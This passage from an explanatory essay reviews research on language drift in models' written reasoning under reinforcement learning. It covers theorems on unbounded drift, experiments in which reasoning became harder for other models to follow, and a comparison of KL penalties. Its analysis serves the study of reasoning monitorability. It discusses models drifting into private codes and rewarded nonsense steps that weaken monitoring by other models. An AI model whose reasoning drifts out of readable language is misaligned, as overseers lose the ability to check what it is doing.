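Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training often rewards only a correct final answer. The model reads its own reasoning to produce that answer, so it is in effect both generator and reader, and the two change together. In the translation game, the same joint change led "punk" to mean a child. Sullivan and Koller studied whether reasoning text can drift in a similar way.

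They define drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts of KL(P ‖ π)

where P is an ideal distribution of human reasoning and answers, and π is the model. Nobody can calculate P, but they can still prove things about it. They have three theorems:

- **Reinforcement learning on answers sets no limit on drift.** For any amount of drift, there is a way to reach it without the reward ever falling. The proof moves the model towards the reasoning that people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer.
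- **Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit.** The examples include the reasoning, and a model whose fit to them never gets worse can move only a finite distance from human language.
- **Limiting drift limits reward.** Whatever drift an engineer allows, allowing some larger amount makes a higher maximum reward possible.

The third theorem may be less serious than it sounds. To get the maximum reward, a model must always give the best answer, so it must assign zero probability to every other answer. People sometimes give those other answers, which makes the divergence infinite. If people are right 90% of the time and a model is right 99.9% of the time, this contributes 0.37 nats to the divergence. At 99.9999%, it contributes 1.06. Gaining the last 0.1 percentage points of accuracy therefore nearly triples this contribution, even though the model's reasoning doesn't have to change.

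Sullivan and Koller argue that this still counts as language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that wrote human-like faulty reasoning and then the right answer would be using the words in a different sense. That is a fair point about very hard problems, but it doesn't apply to a model that reasons as people do and makes fewer slips. They acknowledge that the theorems don't establish how steep the trade-off is, and that some tasks may need very little drift for a good enough reward. Kirchner and colleagues measured a similar trade-off, for one task and one method, when they gave up some accuracy to get solutions people could check.

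Sullivan and Koller's divergence also runs in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty and, like a supervised loss, averages over what people write. Suppose a model writes ordinary human reasoning half the time and a private code the other half. It still gives every human text half its normal probability, so its drift by their measure is only about 0.69 nats. If the baseline matches human language and gives the code a probability of one in a billion, the usual divergence is 9.7 nats. The usual penalty is therefore much better at discouraging new codes.

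The first theorem covers training on reward alone, so it doesn't show that drift is unlimited under a KL penalty. If the reward is between 0 and 1, the optimum derived earlier gives every text at least exp(−1/β) times its baseline probability. Drift by Sullivan and Koller's measure can then exceed the baseline's by at most 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. The same limit applies to the usual divergence. The limit is loose, since a generator that always wrote "Cole" reached only 1.2 nats.

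### Testing drift in reasoning

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, with five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised fine-tuning for each. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from its start to nine-tenths of the way through, and had three other small models guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the problem. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

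For two of the three models, reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. On a summary score where negative values mean harder to follow, Llama scored −0.24 and Gemma −0.17. These differences remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen scored 0.02, which is practically no difference.

Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift occurs when a model has to learn a new skill. Before training, Qwen could often solve the problems but then kept writing further problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few before training. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models and one set of problems, so some other difference between Qwen and the other two could be responsible. The readers may also have found the supervised models' reasoning easier because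 it imitated a familiar style of worked solution.

The examples are mild compared with the illegible text that some larger models produce. In one problem, a dog groomer charges $100 less a 30% discount. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model called the $100 "the cost of the dog", then correctly answered $70. In another, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and got full marks, because 23 was the right answer. A person can work out what both solutions mean, but only by not taking them literally.

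Different runs also drifted in different ways. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following each other's reasoning than supervised models were. A second model trained on the same problems may therefore be a poor monitor of the first.

Sullivan and Koller list no KL weight for these runs, and they did not compare runs with and without a penalty. They have not yet run an experiment on the third theorem. The closest evidence they cite is from DeepSeek, where a penalty for mixing languages made a model's reasoning more readable but reduced its performance. That penalty targeted one visible behavior, so we can infer little from it about how much a general KL penalty would reduce performance.

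### Penalties in supervised fine-tuning

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied a KL penalty, though in supervised fine-tuning. They trained models on mathematics or programming and measured changes in unrelated behaviour, such as truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and agreement with a user's opinions. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models at several penalty weights.

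| Penalty weight | Average change in behaviour (percentage points) | Clear changes, out of 112 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The penalty halved the average change at the largest weight but had little effect at the smallest. It undid improvements as well as damage, just as the penalty on the BBC summariser preserved its baseline's fabrications.

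Across four models, reinforcement learning changed these behaviours by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 5.0 for supervised fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict Sullivan and Koller, because their theorems compare the largest drift each method allows, and they accept that a particular supervised run can drift more than a particular reinforcement learning run. The two studies also measured different things, and a model could refuse the same requests as before while its reasoning became harder to follow. Elcock and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.005 in all their reinforcement learning runs, so they can't tell how much of the stability came from the penalty. They also ran each combination of model, method and task only once.

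### How widely researchers still use the penalty

Aouad and colleagues call a limit on divergence from a reference model the consensus recipe against over-optimisation, but recent practice varies. Bazzani and Mossing used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, and Elcock and colleagues used half that weight. Wang, Yang and colleagues used no penalty, nor did the best version of *AGPO*. These are mostly research runs on small models, so they are weak evidence of what the largest laboratories do with their main products.

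Some of the penalties that remain are very weak. At a weight of 0.005, the wrong name would need a reward advantage of only about 0.0035. Elcock and colleagues also used a reinforcement learning method that rescales rewards within each group of answers. This at least doubles the difference between rewards of 0 and 1, which weakens the penalty further. Such a weak penalty may be adequate when a program checks a mathematical answer, but it would provide almost no protection with a reader as easy to mislead as the question answering model that accepted "who in anglicans ?".
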